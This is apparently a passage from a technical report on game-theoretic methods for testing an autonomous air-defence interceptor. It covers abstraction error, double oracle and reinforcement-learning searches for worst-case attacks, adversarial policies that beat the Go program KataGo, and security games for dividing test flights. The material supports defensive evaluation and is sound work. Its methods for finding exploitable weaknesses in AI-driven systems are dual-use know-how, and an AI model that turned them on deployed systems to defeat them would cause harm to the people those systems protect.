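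Scoring stages separately can also hide a shortage. Suppose the launcher has two interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of hitting, and two drones arrive one after the other. If the planner scores the first stage alone, firing both interceptors at the first drone looks best, because it raises the chance of a hit to 0.96. The second drone then gets through for certain. Firing one interceptor at each drone would stop both 64 per cent of the time. The first stage's score must therefore include a value for leftover interceptors, as the score of a fixed-length exercise does.

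Mutzari and colleagues' algorithm divides city maps of up to 277,000 points into neighbourhoods, solves a game between one attacking and one defending drone in each, and then decides where to send the defenders. In tests on maps of 80 cities, it beat simpler rules based on earlier work. But an attacking drone can leave its neighbourhood, so the quality of the answer depends on where the algorithm draws the borders. Mutzari and colleagues prove a limit on the error only for maps that meet certain conditions.

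### Checking a coarse model against a finer one

Yang and Zhu (2025), in *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework for Cross-Echelon Decision-Making in Cyber Warfare*, use a coarse game for overall planning and detailed games for the parts that need closer study. They argue that merging states usually hides detail that operators need, and that switching to a detailed game restores it.

The check can fail if the detailed model keeps the coarse model's assumptions. For example, a detailed model of early firing against a mass attack would confirm the wrong figure of 0.65 if it still assumed half decoys and half saturation. A better check fixes the recommended doctrine and lets the enemy choose from its full list of tactics. For early firing, this gives 0.50, which comes from one row of the original table. This check takes much less computation than solving the full game because only one side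 is choosing. Algorithms such as double oracle repeat it and add each damaging tactic to the small game.

### What poker players learned

Poker provides the best measurements of how much abstraction weakens a strategy, because its rules are exact and researchers can compute a strategy's exploitability in small versions of the game. Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to merge equivalent hands without any loss, for example when they differ only in how the suits are labeled. Their method made it possible to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified poker game whose tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Larger games remain too big to solve after lossless merging. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 10<sup>18</sup> states, and the best methods in 2009 could solve games with about 10<sup>12</sup>, so researchers had to merge hands that were not equivalent.

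A finer abstraction can give a worse strategy, contrary to what researchers had assumed. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested abstractions of a poker game with six cards, two each of kings, queens and jacks. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen, the resulting strategy lost up to 272 thousandths of a bet per hand against its best response in the full game. When both could tell all three apart, the strategy lost up to 360. Adding betting options could also make the strategy worse. Strategies from a game where players could only bet everything they had could lose 238, and adding a pot-sized bet raised this to 373. With four bet sizes, the finest version they solved for both players, it fell to 94.

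The depot shows the same effect if the planner adds enemy tactics one at a time.

| Enemy tactics in the game | Recommended probability of firing early | Promised rate | Worst case, full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Direct attack, decoys | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Direct attack, decoys, saturation | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Adding decoys makes the game more realistic but the doctrine slightly worse. The new doctrine usually has the garrison fire late, which is a serious weakness only against saturation attacks, and the game still leaves those out. As the enemy's list of tactics grows, the calculated rate can only fall towards its true value, but the rate the garrison can count on may rise or fall.

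Waugh and colleagues also proved that if the opponent keeps every option, refining a player's own options cannot make that player's strategy more exploitable. For example, if the depot's software can choose only to fire early never, half the time or always, its best guarantee against all three tactics is 0.60. Letting it fire early with any probability that is a multiple of one-eighth raises the guarantee to 0.65. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of games in which players receive private signals.

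In poker it is rarely feasible to leave the opponent's side of the game unsimplified, but the experiment suggests how much doing so helps. With a strategy from a game where the opponent's side was unsimplified, a player who knew nothing about their own card until the shared card appeared could lose at most 219, less than the 272 and 360 above. A test planner with limited time should therefore simplify the weapon's options before the enemy's.

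A small game often has several solutions, and they can perform very differently in the full game. In one of Waugh and colleagues' games, the solver found a strategy that could lose 346, while another solution of the same game could lose only 233. The merged mass attack has the same problem. All three doctrines in its table guarantee 0.65, and finding the best one requires the enemy's full list of tactics.

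Players must also translate moves in the full game into moves in the small one, a difficulty described in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). In poker, an opponent can bet an amount that the small game doesn't include. At the depot, the enemy could send six decoys and three armed drones together, and the software would need a rule for classifying the raid as decoys or saturation. An enemy who learned the rule could design a raid that the software would misclassify.

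Abstraction has still produced excellent players. Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at Texas Hold'em, combined abstraction with methods for refining it and for solving parts of the game in more detail during play. A weapon with a doctrine fixed in advance cannot make such refinements during an engagement.

### When error bounds hold

Suppose each side chooses once, as in the depot game, and replacing any enemy tactic with its group changes the interception rate by at most δ, whichever doctrine the garrison uses. The best doctrine in the small game then guarantees an interception rate in the full game that is within 2δ of the full game's value. The gap can reach 2δ because the small game may overstate that doctrine's guarantee by δ and understate a better doctrine's guarantee by another δ.

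For the averaged mass attack, δ is 0.25, because averaging changes the figure for late firing against decoys from 0.90 to 0.65. The bound therefore allows a shortfall of 0.50, while the real shortfalls are 0.15 for early firing and 0.25 for late, so the bound is correct but not very useful. If two kinds of decoy differed from their average by at most 0.02, merging them would cause a shortfall of at most 0.04. But measuring a rate near one half to within 0.02 takes about 2,400 flights. In practice δ will come from a simulator, so the bound will limit only the gap between the small game and the simulator. The gap between the simulator and a real raid will remain unknown.

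Games with many moves need stronger conditions. Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, trace the error to differences in payoffs and in how likely the players are to reach each situation. Small payoff differences alone don't guarantee a small error. In one of their zero-sum examples, merging two situations introduces no payoff error, yet the player who can no longer tell them apart loses half a point in a game with stakes of about one point. This happens because the opponent's moves affect which situation arises.

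The general formula covers such cases, but calculating it requires knowing the strategies and the best responses to them in the full game. The bounds a planner could calculate beforehand apply only when chance alone accounts for any difference in how the players reach the merged situations. In a combat model, two levels of receiver noise might meet this condition, but two radar pictures that differ because the enemy sent decoys instead of a saturation raid would not. The difference between day and night might qualify, unless the enemy can wait for darkness. The planner also needs a detailed model to compare with the small one, and there may not be one for a new enemy tactic.

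### What to record in a test plan

A reviewer can't judge a small game without knowing what the planner removed from the large one. The test plan should therefore record:

1. The enemy's tactics before any merging, with their settings and combinations, and the reason for deleting any of them.
2. The members of each group, the rule that sets the group's rate, and the largest gap between a member and its group. For the mass attack, the rule is an equal average and the gap is 0.25.
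3. Any options the model takes away from the enemy, separately from those it takes away from the weapon, because only the enemy's can make the weapon look too good.
4. How the software or the umpires classify a raid that falls between two groups.
5. Where the model cuts the engagement into stages, and what an unused interceptor is worth at each cut.
6. Any other doctrines that tie with the recommended one in the small game, and the reason for the choice.
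7. The recommended doctrine's worst result against the full list, next to the promised one. For early firing these are 0.50 and 0.65.
8. Evidence that every variable in the model changes something. Vidra and colleagues found that their software stored a setting for how each scenario was framed but never used it, so a test of its influence returned exactly zero until they fixed the fault.

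## Searching for the worst-case enemy strategy

Checking a doctrine against every enemy tactic would show what it guarantees, but ten identical drones have about 10<sup>133</sup> plans, too many to check. A planner can instead start with a game that includes only a few tactics, search for the tactic that does the most damage to the current doctrine, add it to the game and solve the game again. The search takes thousands of trial raids, so the planner runs it on a simulator and then uses the 40 flights to confirm the results.

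### The double oracle algorithm

The standard method dates from 2003, when McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, planned routes for a robot through a building where an opponent had hidden sensors. An oracle, in this work, is any procedure that returns a best response to a given strategy of the other side. The algorithm uses one oracle for each player:

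1. Give each side a short list of strategies. One strategy each is enough.
2. Solve the small game in which both sides can use only their lists. This gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all its strategies and not only the listed ones.
4. Add the best responses to the lists and return to step 2. If both were already listed, stop, because the two mixtures are optimal in the full game.

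Step 3 also gives two bounds on the value of the full game. Suppose the garrison's best response to the enemy's current mixture stops 82 per cent of raids. The value can't be above 0.82, because the enemy can hold the garrison to that rate by keeping to the mixture. Likewise, the rate that the garrison's current mixture achieves against the enemy's best response is a lower bound.

At the depot, suppose the garrison's list starts with early firing and the enemy's with a direct attack.

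| Round | Garrison's list | Enemy's list | Value of the small game | Garrison's best response (upper bound) | Enemy's best response (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early | direct | 0.90 | early, 0.90 | decoys, 0.50 |
| 2 | early | direct, decoys | 0.50 | late, 0.90 | decoys, 0.50 |
| 3 | early, late | direct, decoys | 0.82 | either, 0.82 | saturation, 0.48 |
| 4 | early, late | direct, decoys, saturation | 0.65 | either, 0.65 | decoys or saturation, 0.65 |

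In round 3 the search gives a value of 0.82, with the garrison firing early one time in five. The enemy's oracle then finds saturation, and the value falls to 0.65. In round 4 neither oracle finds anything new and the bounds meet, so the search ends.

A planner who ran out of time after round 3 would know that the value lies between 0.50 and 0.82. The lower bound comes from round 1, because always firing early guarantees 0.50, while the newer mixture guarantees only 0.48. The latest doctrine is therefore not always the safest to field, so the planner should record the best guarantee so far.

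The depot's search ended up listing every strategy on both sides. McMahan and colleagues concede that the algorithm is slower in such cases than solving the whole game directly. It saves time in larger games, where most strategies are never listed. In their tests, the opponent had between 16 and 328 possible sensor placements, the robot had a vast number of routes, and the algorithm stopped after 14 to 47 rounds. On a coarse grid of the building, it took 8 seconds, compared with 104 for a direct solution. On a finer grid, it took 18 seconds, compared with 8,713, but the direct method was running short of memory, which exaggerates the difference.

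These games are simpler than a real raid in that the robot can't detect the sensors, so each side chooses once and never reacts. For games in which players respond to each other move by move, theorists have since constructed cases where the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### When the oracle misses something

The guarantee depends on step 3 finding a true best response. Suppose the enemy's oracle in round 3 improves one drone's path at a time, and so never finds a saturation raid, which needs many drones to arrive together. It will return a direct attack or decoys, both already listed, at a rate of 0.82. The algorithm will then stop with both bounds at 0.82, as if the search had succeeded, and the garrison will adopt a doctrine that stops only 48 per cent of saturation raids.

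A doctrine's exploitability is the amount by which its worst-case result falls short of the value of the game. For this doctrine it is 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17. If the search finds a clumsy saturation raid that holds the doctrine to 0.55, the tester knows that the exploitability is at least 0.10. A better search can only raise that lower bound. If the search finds nothing, the exploitability could still be anything from zero upwards.

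Finding an attack by search proves that the weapon has a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is safe, even after many attempts. If 10,000 plans drawn at random all fail to bring the rate below the promised figure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of all plans would do so. With 10<sup>133</sup> possible plans, that could still include up to about 3 × 10<sup>129</sup> successful ones, and the enemy needs only one and won't choose at random.

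A weakness found by the search may not be real. Simulated raids are noisy, and a search picks out the worst results. Suppose it tries 20 tactics in ten simulated raids each, and the interceptor's true success rate against every tactic is 0.65. The chance that the interceptor will succeed in four or fewer of the ten raids against at least one tactic is still 86 per cent. Testers should therefore repeat the worst tactic in fresh simulated raids to confirm the result. They should then test it in flight, because the tactic may depend on errors in the simulator, such as a drone that turns more sharply than any real one could.

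### Opponents that learn

McMahan and colleagues could use an exact oracle because finding a robot's best route is easy, but it is much harder to find the best way to fly ten drones against software that reacts to them. Policy-space response oracles, a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the loop of the double oracle algorithm but replaces the exact oracle with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At the depot, the method would freeze the garrison's current mixture, train a program to fly the drones against it over many thousands of simulated raids, and add the trained program to the enemy's list.

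The method also has to estimate the payoff table by simulation. With 20 programs on each side, simulating 100 raids for each of the 400 pairings takes 40,000 raids, and each estimated rate could still be off by up to about 10 percentage points. Because learning gives only an approximate best response, the lower bound in the depot's table is no longer proven.

League training is a looser version of the same idea. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main players trained against a large pool of opponents that included their own past versions, so that they could still beat old tactics. The pool also included "exploiters", programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others. A test team needs mostly exploiters, because it is looking for weaknesses in a finished weapon rather than training a good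 all-round player.

Testers can also search for bad situations without training an opponent, which takes less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which collects many different settings in which a program does badly and does not depend on how the program works inside. For the interceptor, it could collect starting positions and raid sizes that lead to poor performance. A tester would still need a trained opponent to represent an enemy who reacts during the raid.

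### Hidden weaknesses in Go programs

The clearest evidence on how hard a weakness can be to find comes from the board game Go, where the best programs have long outplayed every human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs could make only legal moves. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its internal parameters, and KataGo didn't change while they trained. A test team with a copy of a weapon's software is in much the same position, as is an enemy who can run the software from a captured interceptor.

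The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of its games against a KataGo that played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that removed the weakness, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. They ran the search again against the repaired program and found a second, unrelated weakness. The second attacker used 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 97 per cent of its games against a KataGo that looked at 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best humans. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo looked at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

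Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A long record of wins against strong opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a program would do against the worst opponent it could meet. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses in the three years before their directed search found them. Officials who want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous weapons to expand may likewise miss weaknesses that a directed search would find.

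A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the second weakness by studying the attacker's games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without any help from a computer. The attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs that it had never trained against. The attacker plays worse than an amateur, so it should have won none. An enemy without a copy of the interceptor's software might likewise find a weakness by practising on similar software.

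In December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions from the known attack to the program's training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the second, they alternated between training an attacker and repairing the program for nine rounds. In the third, they built a new Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause of the vulnerability. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are so strong, the opponent has few legal moves and the researchers already knew one attack to defend against.

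| Defence | Positions examined per move | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

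After nine rounds of repairs, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, but it often lost to new ones. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row needed less than 5 per cent of the compute used for the program it beat. At the depot, the interceptor could likewise pass all the old tests after a contractor had fixed every fault the testers reported, and still fail a new search.

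The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine did poorly, so a tester who had stopped at one of those rounds might have wrongly declared the program safe. But the last attacker, which trained for longer, beat every earlier version of the program, even when the program searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the versions from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were no more robust than the final one, and that their attackers had got stuck during training.

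The defences still made the program harder to exploit when it searched more positions per move. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of its games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096. An enemy with little computing power might give up. Over the nine rounds, searching for attacks took 18 times as much compute as the repairs, so a test programme that budgets for repairs but not for further searches will leave out most of the work.

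Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods such as policy-space response oracles might remove these weaknesses automatically, but they didn't test that. The newest KataGo network in their experiments dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later networks are safer.

A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, whereas a simulated raid is only a model, so some attacks found by simulation will fail at the depot. But successful attacks may be easier to find in air defence than in Go, because a weapon's software will rarely have had anything like KataGo's training and an enemy has far more freedom than a Go player.

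### Searches for swarms and wargames

Recent military work uses similar searches, usually to produce good strategies or fair games, and its measurements are weaker evidence about the worst case.

An and Zhou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Game-Theoretic Resource Allocation on Graphs*, turned Colonel Blotto into a game with many moves. Two players hold resources at the points of a small network and move them along its links at the same time, until one controls more points than the other. The network could represent bunkers and roads, and the resources robots. On a symmetric network with a fixed starting position, the better of two standard learning methods won 80 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. When the learner had seven units against eight, training raised its win rate only from 17 to 24 per cent.

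Two other results matter more to testers. A program trained against one fixed opponent, from a fixed starting position, won every game against that opponent but only about half of its games against one that moved at random. Training from varied starting positions made the programs more general but lowered their win rate against the opponent they had trained on.

When two learning programs trained against each other, each won about half the time. Equally matched players would get that result in a fair game whether they were good or bad. Two rock-paper-scissors programs that always play rock will draw every game against each other, but each will lose every game to an opponent that plays paper. Measuring exploitability would mean freezing one of the trained programs and training a new opponent against it, which An and Zhou did not do. In a separate paper accepted in 2025, they also applied the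 double oracle algorithm to placing robots on networks.

Other researchers use co-evolution, which keeps a population of strategies for each side. A program scores each strategy against the opposing population, discards the weaker ones and replaces them with mixtures and random variations of the survivors. Żychowski and Mańdziuk tested this method on 520 artificial games about protecting computer networks and warehouses in *Coevolutionary Approach to Sequential Stackelberg Security Games* (2022). The computing time stayed almost constant as the games grew. The attackers' population contained the true best response to the defence in more than 84 per cent of cases, and in the rest the method scored the defence against a weaker attack. Among the games that an exact method could also solve, co-evolution found the optimal defence in 29 of 45 network games and 38 of 60 warehouse games.

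The method can also lose strategies it found earlier. When Żychowski and Mańdziuk scored attackers only against the single best defence, all the attackers became copies of the answer to it. The defenders then moved to another strategy, the attackers followed, and the population no longer contained the answer to the first defence. At the depot this would produce an endless cycle in which the garrison fires early, the enemy switches to decoys, the garrison fires late, the enemy switches to saturation, and the garrison returns to firing early. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by never removing a strategy from its lists.

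Scoring attackers by their average against all defences causes a different problem. Across the depot's two doctrines, saturation gets through an average of 40 per cent of the time and decoys 30 per cent, so a small population might keep saturation and discard decoys. The garrison would then always fire early, expecting to stop 80 per cent of raids, and decoys would get through half the time. Żychowski and Mańdziuk got the best results by scoring each attacker by its highest payoff against any of the ten best defences.

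Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Balanced Wargames*, co-evolved air attacks and air defences. The researchers, from Michigan State University and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, built a simple two-dimensional simulator. An attack had seven adjustable settings, such as the number of fast or low-flying targets. A defence had 15, including the number of launchers, their range and how many rounds they fire at once. The program scored each strategy on cost and damage against the whole opposing population. It ended with 13 attacks and 24 defences, and the researchers ran all 312 pairings.

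Each side judged the results of the 312 fights by its own weighting of cost against damage. At first the two judgements conflicted in 239 fights, and the defence won 63 of the remaining 73. To make the game fair, the researchers changed the weightings until each side won 94 fights. This changed only the definition of a win, since the strategies and the results of the fights stayed the same.

A weapons tester would instead use the same 312 results to report the most damage any attack did to each of the 24 defences. That figure would still cover only 13 attacks, which the program had selected for their scores against the whole population of defences. A better test of one particular defence would be to freeze it and start a new search against it alone. Raj and colleagues do something close to this when they hold one side fixed while the other evolves for five generations, but they then let the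 fixed side evolve.

### What to report

A test report of "no successful attack found" is hard to interpret unless it also describes the search. It should first give the search's length, in simulated raids and computing time, and the worst interception rate found at several points during the search. If that rate was still falling when the search ended, the search was too short. It also helps to compare the computing power used for the search with that used to train the weapon's software. The successful searches against Go programs used between 0.13 and 26 per cent of the training compute, so a search that used a thousandth of a per cent and found nothing is weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

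The report should list every restart, including failed ones, and its starting point. If a single run has a 30 per cent chance of finding saturation, ten independent runs will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time, but ten runs that share a blind spot, such as moving one drone at a time, will all miss it. Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an earlier, less specialised program to get more varied attacks, and one of these attackers found a new kind of weakness.

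Reviewers also need to know what the simulated enemy could do, such as how many drones it had, how fast they flew, and whether it could practise against the real software. The planner sets these limits when describing the adversary, and they should appear next to the search result, along with any error from merging the enemy's tactics.

Finally, the report should give the gap between the upper and lower bounds and state which of them, if either, has been proved. Suppose the testers stop the depot's search after round 3, with the doctrine that fires early one time in five, and have learned the enemy's responses instead of calculating them.

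| Figure | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rate promised by the small game | 0.82 | valid only if the enemy keeps to direct attacks and decoys |
| Worst rate found by the search | 0.48 | an upper limit on the doctrine's guarantee, once fresh raids confirm it |
| Guaranteed rate against every practicable tactic | unknown | needs an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof |

Testers can measure how well a search finds faults by adding a known weakness to a copy of the interceptor's software and giving the copy to a search team that doesn't know what the weakness is. If three searches in ten find the planted fault, a single search that finds nothing in the real software is weak evidence that it has no such fault. The measurement applies only to faults of a similar kind, so it's worth planting several different ones, including at least one that the enemy can exploit only by coordinating many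 drones.

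## Dividing limited test events among scenarios

A simulator search can find more tactics that cause damage than the testers have flights to examine. At the depot they have 40 flights, and a flaw in any scenario they skip will probably remain in the fielded weapon. Airport police face a similar problem when they have fewer patrols than terminals. Game theorists developed a model called the security game for the police, and testers can use it by reinterpreting its terms.

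### The model

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines a security game between a defender, who places a limited number of resources on targets, and an attacker, who picks one target.

| Term | At an airport | In a test plan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | a terminal | a scenario, such as a decoy raid |
| Resource | a patrol | a test campaign |
| Coverage | the chance that a patrol is at the terminal | the chance that testers find a flaw in the scenario and engineers fix it |
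| Attacker | someone choosing a terminal to bomb | an enemy who exploits what the testers missed |

Write *c<sub>t</sub>* for the coverage of target *t*. Each target has four payoffs: the defender's and the attacker's if the attack meets a covered target, marked with a superscript *c*, and the same two if it meets an uncovered one, marked *u*. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker. An attack on *t* is then worth, on average,

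$$U_d(t)=c_t\,U_d^c(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t),\qquad U_a(t)=c_t\,U_a^c(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t)$$

to the defender and the attacker.

The defender moves first. The attacker learns the coverage probabilities, but not where the patrol will be on a given night, and then strikes the target with the highest *U<sub>a</sub>*. The attacker again breaks ties in the defender's favor, which the defender can generally ensure by shifting a small amount of coverage.

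The planner can find the best coverage as the garrison did for the two enemy types, by guessing the response and optimising around the guess. Columbia University's *lecture note 16 stackelberg games* gives the general form. For each target *t\** in turn, a planner with *K* resources solves

$$\max_{c}\ U_d(t^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_a(t^*)\ge U_a(t)\ \text{for every } t,\qquad \sum_t c_t\le K,\qquad 0\le c_t\le 1 .$$

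This is a linear programme, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Ordinary software solves large linear programmes quickly. Each one finds the best coverage that leads the attacker to *t\**. The planner solves one per target and keeps the best result.

Working with coverage also keeps the problem small. A tester with ten campaigns can choose ten of 100 scenarios in about 17 trillion ways, but a coverage plan is only 100 numbers, one for each scenario.

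### One campaign for three scenarios

Suppose the interceptor's software has one flaw in each of the depot's three scenarios. If the enemy uses a tactic whose flaw engineers haven't fixed, the garrison loses 10 units for decoys, 6 for saturation and 4 for a direct attack. If they have fixed it, the garrison loses nothing. The enemy gains whatever the garrison loses. Each flaw appears at only one of 40 equally likely settings of the raid, such as a particular gap between the decoys and the real drone. A full campaign of 40 flights in one scenario, one at each setting, will therefore find the flaw, while ten flights at different settings have a one-in-four chance of finding it. The testers have only 40 flights to divide among the three scenarios.

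At the start, the enemy does best by using decoys, which cause an expected loss of 10. Devoting 0.4 of the campaign to decoys lowers that loss to 6, the same as for saturation. The testers then have to reduce both losses together, and it takes another 0.2 of the campaign on decoys and 0.33 on saturation to lower both to 4, the loss from a direct attack. The remaining 0.07 is spread over all three scenarios.

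The algebra gives the same answer. If the final loss is *v* everywhere, a scenario with loss *L* needs coverage 1 − *v*/*L*, and the three coverages must add up to 1:

$$3 - v\left(\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)=1,\qquad v=\tfrac{120}{31}\approx 3.87 .$$

| Plan | Decoys | Saturation | Direct attack | Loss if the enemy picks the worst scenario | Average loss if the enemy picks at random |
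|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security game | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| Shares proportional to loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| Everything on decoys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

In whole flights, the security-game plan is 25 decoy raids, 14 saturation raids and one direct attack, with a worst loss of 3.9.

Proportional shares give too many flights to direct attacks, where the garrison would lose only 4 even without testing. If the enemy picks its attack at random, the testers should use every flight on decoys, because each flight there reduces expected loss the most. The security-game plan has a lower expected loss than this all-decoy plan if there is more than about a one-in-five chance that the enemy knows where the weapon is weak.

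If the two sides chose at the same time, the enemy's equilibrium strategy would be to use direct attacks in 15 of every 31 raids, saturation in ten and decoys in six. Direct attacks would be the least damaging tactic but the most common, and they would have had one test flight. An official reading the combat reports might well demand more tests of them. Those extra tests would neither help nor hurt against that mixture of raids, but they would leave the weapon weaker against decoys, and the enemy could switch to using decoys more often.

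### Drawing scenarios by lot

Sometimes the testers can't split a campaign, for example because setting up the range for a mass raid takes the whole budget. They can then choose the scenario by lottery. They put 31 balls in a bag, 19 marked decoys, 11 marked saturation and one marked direct attack, and run the whole campaign in the scenario they draw. The enemy knows what is in the bag but not which ball was drawn, so the expected loss is again 3.87 whatever the enemy does.

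With two indivisible campaigns, the coverages are 25/31, 21/31 and 16/31, and the testers must not draw the same scenario twice. They can lay the three coverages end to end along a line of length 2, pick a random point in the first half, and test the scenarios at that point and one unit further along. This selects decoys and saturation with probability 15/31, decoys and direct attack with probability 10/31, and saturation and direct attack with probability 6/31. The method works for any number of campaigns, as long as each campaign can go to any single scenario.

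The lottery depends on secrecy, which is much harder to keep in testing than in policing. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) addresses the problem that attackers can exploit predictable patrols and checkpoints. Police can draw a new schedule every day, so an attacker who learns where the dogs were on Monday knows little about Tuesday. A test campaign happens once, and the weapon may then serve for ten years. An enemy who learns which scenario the testers drew can use one of the others throughout that time. The average loss is then 7.55, worse than the 6.0 from always testing decoys and announcing it.

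Splitting the flights needs less secrecy than a lottery, because an enemy who has read the plan of 25, 14 and one flights still doesn't know which flaws the testers found. So testers should probably split a campaign where they can and use a lottery only where they can't. A lottery is also useful against a contractor, and then it has to stay secret only until the contractor can no longer change the weapon.

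### Tests that miss, and flaws that stay

The example assumes that a flight at the right setting always exposes the flaw. If it does so only 80 per cent of the time, a full campaign provides a total coverage of only 0.8, and the testers should drop direct attacks. They should put 69 per cent of the flights on decoys and 31 per cent on saturation, which leaves a worst loss of 4.5. Direct attacks stay in the plan only if the detection rate is above about 93 per cent.

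The best plan is very different when flaws can appear at any setting. Suppose each flight in a scenario has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the flaw there, independently of the other flights. The chance that the flaw is still undetected after *n* flights is then 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, so the first few flights reduce the risk more than later ones. The best split is 18 decoy raids, 13 saturation raids and nine direct attacks, with a worst loss of about 1.55. A lottery that gave all 40 flights to one scenario would have a worst loss of 3.9, because most of the later flights would test for a flaw that earlier ones had already found.

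If each flight has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing a flaw, flying all 40 against decoys would still leave an expected loss of 6.7 in that scenario. That is more than the loss from saturation without any testing, so all 40 should go to decoys. How evenly to spread the flights therefore depends on how likely each one is to reveal a flaw, which testers have to guess before they start. They can improve the guess by planting known faults, as they would to measure how well a search works.

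These figures are for an enemy that knows the plan but not the results. If it could find out which flaws had survived, perhaps by practising on a captured interceptor, the split of 18, 13 and nine would leave an average loss of about 3.8 instead of 1.55.

The testers may also find a flaw that engineers cannot fix, such as a radar that can track only a few objects at a time, whatever software it runs. Suppose that knowing about this weakness lets the garrison post a gun crew on nights when a saturation raid seems likely, which cuts the loss from 6 to 3. For decoys and direct attacks, coverage still removes the whole loss. The best plan now gives saturation 0.46 of the campaign instead of 0.35, because each saturation flight reduces the loss by only half as much as before and the enemy would attack that way if it got fewer flights. Decoys get the other 0.54, and the worst loss rises to 4.62.

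If knowing about the weakness doesn't help, the enemy can always inflict a loss of 6 with saturation. Every plan that spends at least 0.4 of the campaign on decoys is then equally good, so the model gives no basis for dividing the remaining flights. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the best coverage can stop being unique in exactly this situation, when the attacker does as well against a covered target as its best overall result. The remaining flights are still useful outside the model, because a commander deciding whether to field the interceptor would want to know about the weakness.

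### When the enemy wants something else

The garrison and the enemy need not value the same things. Suppose half of the garrison's loss from decoy raids comes from wasted interceptors falling on a village, and the enemy doesn't care about the village. It values a successful decoy raid at 5, and the other two at 6 and 4 as before. The three linear programmes then give these results:

| Scenario the enemy is assumed to choose | Garrison's smallest loss |
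|---|---|
| Decoys | 6.49 |
| Saturation | 3.24 |
| Direct attack | 3.24 |

The tester keeps either of the last two, which both give coverage of 0.35 to decoys, 0.46 to saturation and 0.19 to direct attack. The enemy is indifferent between all three, and a tiny shift of coverage towards decoys makes it avoid decoys.

Korzhyk and colleagues study the case where the attacker can't observe the defender's plan, so both sides in effect choose at once. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium. They prove that in every security game the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best result. The defender's own losses therefore don't affect its equilibrium strategies, much as the weight on civilian aircraft didn't affect the garrison's choice of firing doctrine.

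They also prove that the Stackelberg coverage is an equilibrium coverage if a resource able to cover several targets can also cover any subset of them. The condition holds whenever each campaign covers one scenario. A tester can therefore choose the coverage without knowing whether the enemy has seen the plan, though the expected result still depends on that. The garrison loses 3.24 against an enemy who sees the plan and 3.87 on average against one who chooses blindly, because the latter will sometimes use decoys.

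The proof assumes the enemy's values are known. If the enemy wants to hit the village, it will send decoys and the loss will be 6.49. The earlier plan of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 holds the loss to 3.87 whatever the enemy wants. Trusting the estimate of the enemy's values can lower the loss by at most 0.63 but could raise it by 2.62, so trusting it is worthwhile only if the tester is at least about 80 per cent sure it is right.

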